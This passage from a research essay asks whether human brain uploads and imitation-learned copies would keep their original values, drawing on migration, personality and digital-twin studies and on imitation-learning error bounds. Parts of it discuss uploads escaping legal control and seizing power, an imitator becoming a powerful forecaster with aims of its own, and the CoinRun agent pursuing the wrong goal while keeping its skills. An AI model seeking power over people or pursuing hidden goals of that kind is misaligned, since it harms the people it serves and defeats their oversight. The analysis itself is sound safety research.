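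A comparison with machine learning suggested to Dai that people behave sensibly only within a small region of possible situations and badly almost everywhere around it. Dai had previously thought that human judgement failed only in a few odd cases. Dai now thinks a person's value judgements may be close to random outside that region. If so, it would be a mistake to treat those judgements as what the person really wants, let alone to reshape the world to fit them.

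Manipulation makes the problem worse because a manipulator deliberately searches for the bad cases. Researchers can often make an image classifier give an absurd answer by changing a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. Dai suspects that some arguments affect people in a similar way, because they are extremely persuasive but wrong. Cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism may be examples that people found without special technology. Someone able to run copies of an upload could try thousands of arguments on them, keep the one that worked and use it on the original.

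Dai also describes a dilemma about defending one's values. People who are sure their values are right can block every message that might change them. Those who think they still have something to learn can't, because the messages they want to hear arrive the same way as the ones that might corrupt them. An upload could keep its values fixed by refusing all new ideas, but it would also give up the changes the original person had hoped for.

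The people who replied to Dai mostly accepted that humans behave badly on some inputs, but they disagreed about how closely this resembles the failures of machine learning. One researcher expected people's quick, intuitive judgements of value to be horribly wrong anywhere outside present conditions, but was not convinced that the same holds for explicit reasoning. People can notice that a case is strange and stop to think, which an image classifier doesn't do. The researcher added that explicit reasoning has worked well in surroundings very different from those of our ancestors. The image classifiers, by contrast, failed on pictures almost identical to ones they could handle.

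A later contributor to the debate about evolution explained why values based on reasoning might survive better in new environments. The sweet tooth responds to a sensation, so saccharin can satisfy it without providing sugar. Educated adults more often frame their goals in concepts, so someone who objects to cruelty can recognise it in a form their ancestors never met, such as a program that makes an upload suffer for a million subjective years.

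Dai accepted that quick reactions and careful reasoning can check each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted to believe. A person can also be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Even someone who notices the confusion may not know how to respond safely. Dai thought it plausible that explicit reasoning would eventually lead people to the right judgements if they had enough time and friendly people to talk to, though perhaps only the small fraction who are especially good at such reasoning.

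The success of explicit reasoning is better evidence that it works for questions of fact than for questions of value. Engineers who reason badly about a bridge learn from its collapse, but someone who reasons badly about whether ten copies deserve ten shares gets no comparable feedback. Such feedback isn't always necessary, since mathematicians built up their subject for centuries largely by judging whether ideas made sense. But people who reason at length about religion mostly end up with the one they were born into. Moral reasoning seems to fall between mathematics and religion. Some people came to reject slavery while almost everyone around them accepted it, partly by applying ideas about fairness that they already held.

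Dai's worries also apply to the standard of endorsed change. Someone has to explain life as an upload to the earlier person before that person can give an informed verdict on it, and what they choose to explain, and in what order, may influence the verdict. Dai saw the same difficulty for a well-meaning AI, which might corrupt its user's values by asking about an unfamiliar choice.

### How far a change of country can stand in for uploading

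Migrants are a better guide to uploads than the history of the species, because they show what happens to adults whose values have already formed. But they go through a much smaller change than an upload would. They keep their bodies, live at the same pace as everyone else and are not copied. A Pole in London still has to earn a living, get on with neighbours and care for ageing parents. Much of the change is in how often migrants meet familiar situations, which is the milder kind of distribution shift. The studies also don't cover people who gain great power over others or live for centuries.

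Migrants also join an existing society. They can copy the neighbours, ask a cousin who moved earlier, and learn from people who have spent their lives working out how to behave in that country. The first uploads would have nobody to copy. Judging by the Poles in Britain, the values of later uploads would probably move towards those of the uploads already there, so the character of the first few might matter a great deal to the rest.

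People who volunteer for uploading may, like migrants, choose a life that suits them. But migrants to Britain can visit first and have an at least roughly accurate idea of life there, while volunteers for uploading would have to guess what their new life would be like.

Some of what protects migrants' values could also protect an upload's. Rudnev (2013) quotes a finding by Schiefer that people with a migration background are less strongly guided by the surrounding society in their attitudes to other groups, because they are also exposed to the culture they came from. Old friends could protect an upload in a similar way. An upload could also keep a part of its life where its old values were still of some use, like the police officer with an independent hobby.

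The studies of migrants leave out the judgement that matters most here, whether the migrants would have approved beforehand of how they changed. Researchers could ask emigrants before they leave which of their priorities they would be glad to see change, which they would be sorry to lose, and what they would think of someone who had lost them. Two years later, the researchers could compare those answers with what had happened. Volunteers for uploading could answer the same questions before a scan and leave their answers with friends whom the upload could not overrule.

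## An upload that runs fast, is copied and holds power

A simulated village could give an upload back its body and neighbours, but the upload would still be software. Whoever controlled the upload could speed it up, copy it or change its code. It might also come to hold more power than any human has had.

### Hanson's world of working copies

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, considers what would happen if engineers learned to copy brains before anyone could design a mind from scratch. He imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy could earn a lawyer's wages and repay a loan for its hardware, so she agrees, provided its life would be worth living. She has the same reason to agree to each further copy until wages fall to the lowest level she would accept. Even if most uploaded lawyers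 refused such offers, a few who accepted would be enough for this to happen, and a large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one woman.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) extends this to a whole society. A typical upload there runs at about a thousand times human speed, and most wages go to copies of about a thousand people. Uploads work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day for little more than the cost of their hardware. Short-lived copies do most of the work, and stop running or retire when their task ends. No human has lived this way, but the uploads' simulated surroundings would be familiar and pleasant. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes Hanson, who expects that shared virtual spaces will often look like offices, bedrooms, bars and parks, and that nobody in them will feel hunger or intense pain.

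Hanson nevertheless expects uploads to stay recognisably human, because he too thinks that people can't redesign a brain they don't understand. *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a 2016 mailing-list exchange between Hanson and a critic, compares the task to extracting a clean general design from dozens of tangled old financial programs without their source code. Engineers in Hanson's scenario therefore find some useful adjustments but can't reorganise a mind. He expects uploads to lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting, for example, but to keep their main human abilities. He expects the features that support social life to last longest.

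Moravec expected the same economic pressure to change uploads until they were no longer human, so he and Hanson disagree mainly about whether anyone would know how to rebuild a mind piece by piece.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that Hanson claims to avoid the philosophy of mind but quietly assumes that uploads are as human as we are. Even if this assumption is right, an upload could remain human and still lose the values the original person wanted to keep. Foragers, medieval farmers and modern accountants are all recognisably human but hold different values, and Hanson himself expects uploads to reject many of the values his readers hold dear.

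### Human values with superhuman power

A single upload could become a vast population of very fast thinkers. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a critical article on Hanson's book, warns that humanity probably could not keep up with them.

Roger Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading*, thinks powerful uploads could be disastrous even if they kept their values perfectly. An upload would have human desires, including desires for power, security and advantages for its relatives. Having these desires is different from caring about other people's, and humans are selfish enough to need locks and police. The legal system can restrain people of ordinary abilities, but an upload that improved itself could escape its control. Even an upload that had raised its IQ to 1,000 would be helpless against one with Stalin's morals and an IQ of 10,000. Dearnaley also doesn't think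 a simulated palace would satisfy a dictator, because much of what dictators want involves imposing their will on other people.

Dearnaley's worry differs from the distribution-shift argument because his uploads can be dangerous with their original values intact. But he also warns that even a very moral person with such abilities might become an autocrat who managed everyone else's life. That could happen because the person's values changed or just because the person had a first chance to act on them.

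One forum writer thinks a faithful upload could help protect humanity from AI, but still describes an uploaded human as in a unique and extreme situation, both very powerful and disconnected from humanity. Speed alone would cause much of this disconnection. To an upload running at a thousand times human speed, a friend's five-second pause would feel like about 83 minutes. Hanson estimates that, because signals take time to travel, uploads running at this speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Old friends still living at human speed might be the most likely to notice that the upload was changing, but they could no longer hold a normal conversation with it.

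One response is to choose the first uploads very carefully. In an exchange about the proposal, Wyeth suggested choosing people skilled in philosophy, so that they would not make an early mistake permanent. Wei Dai, who doubts that human judgement is reliable in unfamiliar conditions, agreed that this would help with that problem, but expected many people to object that the candidates didn't represent them. For example, Dai thinks philosophical skill is correlated with atheism, so atheists would be heavily overrepresented.

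Dai also asked why the first uploads, once in power, would choose to upload everyone else. Wyeth replied that, as one of the first uploads, Wyeth would probably upload many like-minded people next, and would not take sole control. Wyeth may be sincere but has never held that kind of power, so how much the assurance is worth depends on how power affects people.

### Whether power changes people or reveals them

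Dearnaley points out that very few autocrats have served their citizens well, but concedes that they are "possibly a biased sample". People who fight their way to absolute power are probably unusual to begin with, and historians can't compare their values before and after they gained it. Experimenters can avoid this selection bias by giving power to people at random, though only in small amounts and for a short time.

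In experiments published in 2015, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders decide how to divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers, and those with more freedom in how to divide the money, were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. People who had scored higher on honesty beforehand started out fairer, but power affected them too. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour in people who didn't see being moral as central to who they were, but with less selfish behaviour in people who did.

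A lasting change in someone's circumstances is closer to what an upload would experience. In 2014 Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald reported on British lottery winners who were surveyed before and after they won. Those who won more tended to move further to the political right. Their values may have changed, but someone who favoured high taxes out of self-interest before winning may favour low taxes afterwards for the same reason.

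These studies suggest that power makes some people behave worse, but they don't clearly show that it changes what people value. In the earlier notation, power puts people in a new situation x, where their existing way of responding, f, may produce conduct nobody had seen from them before. Years of power may also change f itself, through the rule U by which people learn from experience.

Copying would make it possible to test whether power changes an upload or only reveals what it was already like. Engineers could save a copy of an upload on the day it took office, run the copy ten years later, and give it the same decisions to make as the upload still in office. If the two decided alike, power had only revealed what was already there. If they decided differently, another copy that had spent those ten years in an ordinary job would help to show whether the cause was power or just the passage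 of time.

### Drift over long lives

An upload running at a thousand times human speed would live through a thousand years for each year outside. Nobody knows how much a person would change in that time, but psychologists have measured how personality changes over decades, often by correlating people's scores on a trait at two ages. The correlation is close to 1 if people keep their positions relative to one another, and 0 if the early scores don't help predict the later ones.

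Suppose the correlation over one decade is 0.7, and each decade's changes are independent of earlier ones. After n decades the correlation is

r(n) = 0.7^n.

A fast upload would live through a century in about five weeks of outside time. By then, the correlation between the original person's friendliness and the upload's would be about 0.03, so we could predict almost nothing about how friendly the upload is from how friendly the person was.

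The outcome is very different if part of the trait never changes, perhaps because of the person's genes. Let a be the fixed share of the differences between people, and suppose the influence of the rest shrinks by a factor q every decade. Then

r(n) = a + (1 − a)·q^n.

If a is 0.2 and q is 0.625, the correlation is again 0.7 after one decade, but it is still 0.21 after a century and never falls below 0.20. A ten-year study cannot distinguish these two cases, so we need studies that cover most of a lifetime.

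*Patterns of Continuity* (Fraley and Roberts, 2005) describes a model of personality that combines random events, constant influences, and the ways people and their surroundings affect each other. For people first tested in adolescence, the model predicted that the correlation between their first and later scores would level off at about 0.20, but the data covered no more than thirty years. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) tested the prediction on 1,795 Americans who answered personality questionnaires in adolescence and again fifty years later. The average correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after correction for measurement error.

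That fits the prediction well, but it doesn't prove that any part of personality is fixed. Steady drift with a correlation of 0.79 per decade would also give 0.31 after fifty years, and only 0.10 after a hundred.

Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, found less stability over 63 years. Teachers in Scotland had rated pupils on six characteristics at about age 14. Of those pupils, 174 rated themselves on the same characteristics at about age 77, and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. The earlier and later ratings had no significant positive correlation for any characteristic. In a more complex model that allowed for differences between groups of raters, the correlation was significant for stability of moods (0.26) and close to significant for conscientiousness (0.22).

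Damian and colleagues suggest that the weak correlations may come from the change of raters, since teachers did the first ratings and other people the second. Harris and colleagues' figures for old age support this. Participants' ratings of themselves correlated only 0.26 to 0.48 with ratings made at the same time by people who knew them well. So even a trait that had not changed since school might have shown only a modest correlation. Harris and colleagues also had so few participants that they would miss a true correlation of 0.15 about half the time. The fifty-year study is therefore the better guide.

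Both studies began with teenagers, whose personalities are less settled than adults'. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) discusses a meta-analysis in which about 80% of the differences between people in the oldest age group appeared to be stable. If that were right, an upload of an older person might keep most of its character indefinitely, but the model behind the estimate implies that people are as stable over twenty years as over ten, which doesn't fit the data well.

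Correlations also miss any change that everyone shares. If all uploads became equally more cautious, their relative positions would stay the same. Damian and colleagues found that average scores moved by about half a standard deviation over the fifty years, generally towards greater maturity. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) used eight long-running surveys with 166,971 participants and found that average personality traits changed over life about as much as life satisfaction, income and self-esteem did, and often more. Yet members of the public expected personality to change less than almost anything else they rated. Volunteers for uploading may therefore underestimate how much they would change even in an ordinary lifetime.

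All these studies measured traits rather than values, and they provide no evidence about a life of several centuries. Some influences that keep people stable, such as the lasting effects of genes on the brain, would survive uploading if the model included them. But people also stay much the same because they keep choosing similar work and company, and a thousand-year-old upload might have outlived all the work and company it first chose.

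Hanson expects long-lived uploads to have nearly the opposite problem. He thinks brains become inflexible as they adapt to a particular environment, so uploads would have to retire within a few subjective centuries. If he is right, very old uploads might keep their values but be unable to work out what those values require in a changed world.

### Selection among copies

A population's values can change almost completely without any individual changing. Suppose some uploads are keen to copy themselves and others are reluctant. The two groups start out equal in size and grow by 2% and 1% a period. After t periods, the ratio of keen to reluctant uploads is

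(1.02/1.01)^t,

which is about 138 to 1 after 500 periods. If a period is a week, this takes less than ten years. Even if only one upload in a million were keen at the start, the keen ones would be in the majority after about 1,400 periods. The reluctant uploads would all still have the values they began with.

Biological evolution also favours whatever reproduces fastest, but children differ from their parents and take many years to grow up. A copied upload has all its parent's values and can start work at once. Hanson therefore expects the values of a few extreme early uploads, those willing to work for the lowest pay, to dominate quickly. After that, change would depend on how fast uploads' values drifted with age or adjusted to extreme conditions. Random drift might leave the average upload's values unchanged, but they would shift if uploads that drifted towards enjoying hard work made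 more copies.

In the long run, he expects the most successful uploads to be those that invest in whatever earns more money for further copies. Uploads that copied themselves just for company would multiply for a while but end up with less wealth. The successful ones would also be relaxed about ending a copy that had run out of money, regarding it as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much.

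Lenders could speed up the process by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values. They could also try drugs or torture on an upload, then restart it from the same saved state and try something else. Hanson does not advocate this, and suspects that people's values already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

The size of this loss would depend on what the person hoped to preserve. A woman who only wants to keep her own values can refuse to be copied. Hanson thinks she could live well on her investments, though people like her would be a shrinking share of the population. If she wanted her values to influence the world, she would be much worse off.

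Selection could also work among the copies of one person. Ten thousand copies of the same woman would have slightly different experiences, and most of the next generation might be copied from those who had become most tolerant of overwork. Even if no single copy changed very much, after many generations nearly all of them might have priorities that would have dismayed the original woman.

### Editing one's own mind

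Hanson's uploads can make only limited changes to themselves, but better knowledge of the brain could remove that limit. For example, an uploaded doctor might find it hard to work because she grieves for dead patients, so she reduces her grief slightly. She then sees more patients and is too busy for friends, so she reduces her need for company. Later she reduces her wish for holidays. She approves of each change beforehand and is glad of it afterwards. After thirty edits she works all day, misses nobody and feels nothing when a patient dies, which would have horrified her when she made the first edit.

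Suppose each version of the doctor accepts only edits that change her values by at most ε. After n edits, her values could be as far as n·ε from where they started. If the original doctor would have accepted a total change of at most 10ε, eleven edits of size ε in the same direction would exceed her limit. Edits in unrelated directions partly cancel, so the typical distance grows only with the square root of n, and it takes about a hundred edits of that size to reach 10ε. Economic competition is especially dangerous because it keeps pushing her values in the same direction.

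In a forum discussion about technology that could rewrite what people want, one participant feared that a society might lose almost all its original values through a series of changes, each endorsed by most people at the time. Another replied that this confuses ends with means. Someone who learns that members of a despised group are decent company may start to treat them well but still have the same basic aims. On this view, a rational person has no reason to edit those aims.

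The first participant doubted that people can reliably tell their ends from their means, because evolution gave them many drives without marking which were which. The doctor, for example, may sincerely think of grief as an obstacle to helping her patients, when it was part of caring about them.

### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest safeguard is to run uploads at human speed. An upload's friends could then keep up with it and might notice if something went wrong, though it would not necessarily change less in each year of its life. It would also be cheaper to run than a faster upload, since Hanson expects cost to be roughly proportional to speed. However, running slowly would give up much of the benefit of using uploads for urgent AI safety research. Slow uploads would also be vulnerable if faster ones existed. A society running a thousand times faster would go through a thousand years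 of its own history in one year of theirs, and Hanson thinks that society's instability would limit how long the slow uploads could expect to survive.

Resets would limit drift more directly. Hanson suggests that if uploads go mad or stop learning after a few hundred or thousand years, their owners could go back to backups from before some critical age. A research team could work for ten subjective years, or less than four days outside, then leave its notes and restart from the saved state. If the correlation over a decade is 0.7, no run would take the team further than that from where it began. Wyeth has suggested running an emulation for only twenty seconds to predict which steps in its original's reasoning the original would soon regret.

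But a reset erases friendships, skills and any moral progress the team has made, and some people would regard it as a death. The notes could also carry changed values from one run to the next. By the hundredth run, the team's original minds might quickly adopt a way of working that the first team would have rejected.

A less drastic option is to ask an earlier copy to judge the present upload. Hanson thinks uploads could afford to save a copy at least every five subjective minutes, so there would be many to choose from. He also describes a "safe", a sealed system that lets out only a yes or no. Two uploads can each put a temporary copy inside, where one copy tells the other a secret. The answer shows whether the listener was convinced, without revealing the secret.

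The doctor could test whether she would have endorsed her edits by keeping a saved copy of her earlier self in a safe. The earlier self would hear all the reasons for the edits and answer yes or no. No living person can get such a well-informed verdict from their younger self. But the later doctor might get a yes by being persuasive rather than by being right. And if the earlier self always made the final decision, she might block good changes she couldn't yet appreciate.

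These measures do little about selection among copies. Preventing it would require limits on copying itself. Hanson thinks governments that feel they must act should tax uploads and copies rather than ban them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. In the earlier example, a tax that cut the keen group's growth from 2% to 1.5% would still leave it ahead by about 12 to 1 after 500 periods. The tax would have to remove the group's whole advantage to stop selection. Strict limits would need strong surveillance and global cooperation, because one group that copied itself in secret could eventually outnumber everyone else.

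Dearnaley would make all copies of a person share one vote, so that nobody could gain votes by copying. He would also ban most of the abilities that give uploads an advantage, or allow them only under conditions, which might include a loss of mental privacy, supervision by an AI that is reliably on humanity's side, or changes to make the upload less selfish. Making an upload less selfish would protect other people, but only by altering the values it had hoped to keep. One commenter on the essay would accept editing and controlling an upload in a laboratory if humanity's survival depended on it, but admits that this would mean enslaving a more or less human mind.

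A different drawback of supervision by AI is that someone must first build an AI safe enough to do it. Dearnaley accepts this and concludes that people need to solve AI alignment before they can upload anyone safely. If he is right, uploads would come too late to help with alignment, the problem many of their supporters want them to solve.

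## An upload made by imitating a person's behaviour

Engineers might be able to copy a person much sooner if they didn't have to scan a brain. They could make a fitted copy by recording what the person says and does, then training a model to act the same way. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth argues that this could be a gradual route to uploading, and a way to build an AI that is smarter than its owner but still acts in the owner's interests.

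### From brain emulation to imitation

Wyeth asks whether a much more intelligent agent could reliably be on the side of a less intelligent one. He expects that a faster emulation of himself would be loyal to him, because it would love the same family, care about the same problems and probably feel some affection for him. He concludes that near-perfect alignment between a weaker and a stronger mind is possible in principle, at least for some people.

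He calls this an existence proof, but that is too strong, since nobody has emulated a person and the argument relies on his prediction of how he would feel as a copy. He is confident only that a typical emulation would care about its original at least a little. He thinks near-perfect alignment is possible for some people but not others. He also expects that, without countermeasures, the emulation would drift away from the original, so it would have to keep studying the original to know what that person currently wanted.

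An AI that served one person across a wide variety of tasks would have to predict what that person would want in each one. Wyeth thinks its model of the person would eventually become so detailed that it amounted to an emulation. He doubts that anyone could build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person in any other way. If he is right, a program that learns about someone by watching them is a partial upload, and it should let people keep correcting it until the upload is complete.

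A commenter objected that any powerful goal-seeking program would build an accurate model of the people it dealt with, whether or not it was on their side. Wyeth replied that having a model of a person is different from basing one's decisions mainly on that model. A con artist may understand a victim very well but doesn't decide what to do by asking what the victim would want.

### What the imitator has to learn

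An emulated brain has a great advantage in new situations because it keeps using the same brain. An imitator shares this advantage only if training produces something that works like the person's mind. Wyeth discusses a reason to expect that training won't do this, which he takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. An actress who can predict exactly what you will do must be smarter than you, and she may have aims of her own.

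The argument depends on the difference between behaving like a person and predicting one. A program that simulates a person can produce a lifelike action in a single run. But training usually scores an imitator on the probability it assigned to the action the person took. If that probability was 1 in 10,000, the simulation would have to run tens of thousands of times to estimate it. Training may therefore favour a cleverer system that calculates the probability another way, and that system is not guaranteed to act as the person would in a new setting.

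Wyeth accepts the argument but thinks it also suggests a solution. If the person's next action were certain, a single run of the simulation would predict it, so a cleverer system would have no advantage. He proposes giving the imitator recordings of the person's brain activity and other bodily data, which would leave it much less to guess. Very recent recordings would let the imitator read off a decision the person had already made, so he would use older and older recordings as training went on, forcing it to learn how the person reaches decisions. He would also train it from scratch, because a large existing language model might already be smarter than the person in some ways.

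In a note added to the essay, Wyeth says the biggest obstacle is keeping the imitator from having to predict the outside world. Suppose it has to predict when a woman will get up from her desk, and she gets up whenever her phone rings. If its data don't include the ringing, it also has to predict when people will call her. With enough gaps like this, training would reward general knowledge of the world, and the result might be a powerful forecaster in which the model of the woman is only one part. To avoid this, the data must include everything outside her that affects what she does. Wyeth thinks this would require a very carefully constructed environment, and he isn't sure how hard it would be to make one.

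Engineers could record everything that reached a person in a sealed laboratory, but the person would do very little there that resembled ordinary life, let alone life as an upload. The more completely the engineers controlled the surroundings, the narrower the range P would be, and the greater the distribution shift the upload would face.

Another commenter suggested letting an AI learn about the whole world, including people, and then extracting its model of one person. That model could draw on everything the AI had learned about physics and psychology, and engineers could use it to predict how the person would judge things that person had never seen. But nobody knows how to find one person inside a learned model of the world. Wyeth considers this technically harder than imitation.

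### The same behaviour from different mechanisms

Wei Dai objected in the comments that generalising to unfamiliar conditions is a notorious problem in machine learning, and that he hadn't heard of much progress on it. Wyeth replied that trained systems are rapidly getting better at it and that researchers increasingly understand why. He added that if the problem can't be solved, it might at least be possible to make an imitator's abilities fail along with its values. An incompetent imitator would presumably be less dangerous than a competent one with the wrong aims. But the CoinRun agent kept its skills when it pursued the wrong goal, so abilities and values wouldn't fail together by default.

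A participant in an older forum discussion about emulations raised this difficulty. They considered a method that builds a model of a person and accepts it once its output, perhaps only typed text, is close enough to the person's. The most accurate model might work like a brain and so have a brain's weaknesses, or it might produce the same text in a completely different way. The participant would be much less comfortable switching on the second kind, since nobody could guess what it would do once its surroundings or internal workings changed.

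For example, suppose a man has turned down every alcoholic drink anyone ever offered him. He may dislike the taste, fear for his liver, or be keeping a promise to his wife. A model based on any of these reasons could match his behaviour perfectly. But in a simulated bar, alcohol can't hurt him and the builders can make it taste of anything. He may well accept a drink there if he was worried about his liver, but he may still refuse if he promised his wife, even if she died long ago. A model trained on his refusals has no basis for choosing between these responses.

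Better data could help. The builders could ask him why he doesn't drink, and a recording of his brain might show disgust when he smelled whisky. This is a second reason to want the biometric data in Wyeth's plan. But people often don't know their own reasons, and a brain recording helps only as far as someone, or some training process, can connect it to what he would do elsewhere.

### How small errors grow

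Imitators can also get into unfamiliar situations through their own mistakes. The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict what the person did in each recorded situation. Suppose a copy of a tactful manager, trained this way, sends one curt message and a colleague replies angrily. The real manager never provoked such a reply, so the records don't show how she would handle it. The copy is now more likely to make another mistake, which may take it further from the situations in her records.

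Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly this can go. Suppose the copy makes T decisions in a row, and each has a cost between 0 and 1. Let J be the expected total cost, and let ε be the copy's average error rate in the situations that the person encounters. Then

J(copy) ≤ J(person) + εT².

The bound contains T² because there are T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T later decisions. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, we expect only εT = 0.1 errors along the person's own path, but the bound on the extra cost is 0.001 × 100² = 10.

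That is an upper limit, and the actual number of errors may be far smaller. But suppose the first mistake makes every later decision wrong too. The chance that the copy has gone wrong by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Summed over 100 steps, this gives about 4.9 expected errors, nearly fifty times the 0.1 expected from a test on the person's own path. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that in some problems the extra errors do grow with the square of T.

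The bound also stops being informative quite early. Once T reaches 1/ε, εT² is as large as T, which is the worst possible total for T decisions. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that happens after 1,000 decisions, or about one waking day at one decision a minute. Most mistakes in ordinary life are easy to correct, so a copy might do well for much longer, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

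### Asking the person for corrections

The obvious remedy is to let the copy make mistakes while the person is still there to correct them. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. The copy then acts for a while, and the person says what they would have done in each situation it encountered. The developers add these answers to the data, retrain the copy and repeat the process. The training data gradually come to cover the situations the copy's own behaviour creates.

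Suppose the finished copy has an error rate of ε in those situations. Let u be the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the person takes over immediately afterwards. Then

J(copy) ≤ J(person) + uεT.

If the person can always recover from a wrong decision, so that u is no more than 2, the bound for 100 decisions falls from 10 to 0.2. If one wrong decision can ruin all 100, u is 100 and the bound is 10 again. Corrections therefore help much more with mistakes that people can recover from, such as a curt message, than with mistakes like deleting all the backups.

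Unlike the usual scanning plan, imitation leaves the original person alive to keep answering questions. But the answers would seem very slow to a much faster copy, and the person could only guess about life as an upload.

A copy might need fewer corrections if it asked the person only when it was unsure. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), models of individual crowd workers answered survey questions on the workers' behalf, but passed a question to the worker whenever the model's confidence was below 75%. The models answered 51.1% of the questions themselves, with an average error of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. That may be good enough for a survey, but it seems poor for a copy of someone's values, given that these were the answers the models were confident about. Each model's confidence was the probability it gave to its own answer, which could stay high even in a situation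 it had misunderstood.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

For years, researchers took the T² bound to mean that cloning from recordings was fundamentally worse than asking for corrections. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the penalty for long tasks can disappear. Their method trains the copy with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises it for giving a low probability to what the person actually did. Suppose the learner chooses among N possible rules of behaviour, one of which is exactly the person's, and has n complete recordings. If the person always responds to the same situation in the same way, then with probability at least 1 − δ the copy's expected total reward falls short of the person's by at most

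8R · ln(2N/δ)/n.

R is the largest total reward anyone could earn over the whole task. The bound doesn't depend on how many decisions each recording contains. With a million possible rules, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 recordings would keep the shortfall below 0.01.

The proof considers whole recordings rather than single decisions. Until the copy first departs from what the person would do, both face the same situations. The chance that the copy departs at some point is therefore the same whether we follow the person's path or the copy's. If training makes this chance small, it no longer matters how badly the copy behaves afterwards, because the loss from a departure can't exceed R.

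Foster and colleagues tested this with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the copies did no worse on longer tasks. But the experts they copied were trained programs, which a similar program could presumably imitate almost perfectly. A human is harder to copy, because the result only holds if the learner can represent the person's exact way of responding and uses the same parameters at every step. If reward builds up with each decision, R grows with the length of the task, and so does the bound. If the person's choices are also partly random, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the length, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

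Another difficulty is that n counts complete recordings, and a person has only one life to record. Developers could treat each day as a separate recording, but the guarantee would then cover only a day.

All these results also assume that the copy acts in the same world as the person, and they deal with unfamiliar situations that the copy causes by its own mistakes. If someone moves the copy into a world where it runs a thousand times faster and has nine duplicates, the recordings of the person come from a different world. The results then don't guarantee that the copy will act as the person would, even if it made no errors in the situations the person encountered.

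### Digital twins of real people

People have already built rough imitations of this kind, called digital twins. A typical one is a large language model given a long record of one person's answers and told to answer new questions as that person would. In the study now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues made twins of about 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The twins then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

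People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency when they answered again two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports resulting scores of 0.83 for twins based on the interview and 0.86 for those also given survey answers. Twins given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored 0.74. The score was only 0.66 for economic games, in which people make choices about money, though these games may be the more relevant test of values.

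Later studies use a public dataset called Twin-2K-500, in which 2,058 Americans each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. The first digital twins built from it scored about 0.88 relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the twins a harder test. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people and compared each person's answers with the twin's on 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a miss of one point on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. They also used correlation to measure how well the twins predicted who would give higher or lower answers than other people.

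| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of personal answers made almost no difference to the twins' accuracy, but they improved the correlation. It can rise while accuracy stays the same. For example, if two people answer 2 and 4, twins that both answer 3 are each wrong by one point. Twins that answer 3 and 5 are also each wrong by one point, but they put the two people in the right order.

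The errors matter more for values than their size suggests, because many of them are in the same direction. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those the same model gave with no personal information than to the real person's. The twins were more likely than their originals to say that people are fair and can be trusted, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. Where the record didn't settle an answer, the language model's own tendencies seem to have determined it.

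People tend to stick with the default option. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic published experiment, but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues think the classic result was probably in the model's training data. If so, a twin's good performance on well-known tests is weak evidence of how it would behave in a situation nobody has written about.

### How much of the individual gets through

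A twin can score well by predicting what most people would say. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared twins and similar models with a predictor that gives everyone the average answer to each question. The predictor did better in all four datasets. On Twin-2K-500 it scored 75.6 out of 100, against 72.7 for the twins and 81.6 for people answering the questions a second time. The comparison somewhat favours the predictor because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which the twins didn't have. Even so, a score close to a person's own consistency is not evidence that a twin is a copy of that person.

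To find out how much of the individual the twins had captured, Ahn and colleagues divided each answer into four parts:

answer = average for the question + person's general tendency + person's particular response to this question + noise.

The first part is the same for everyone. Because people in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, the researchers could separate lasting differences between people from noise. General tendencies, such as giving high ratings to everything, made up 6.4% of the variation around the average, and noise made up 38.8%. The remaining 54.8% came from people's lasting responses to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz much more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. This share presumably includes much of what makes a person's values their own. The twins recovered about a tenth of this share, whereas people's own earlier answers to the same questions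 recovered 58%.

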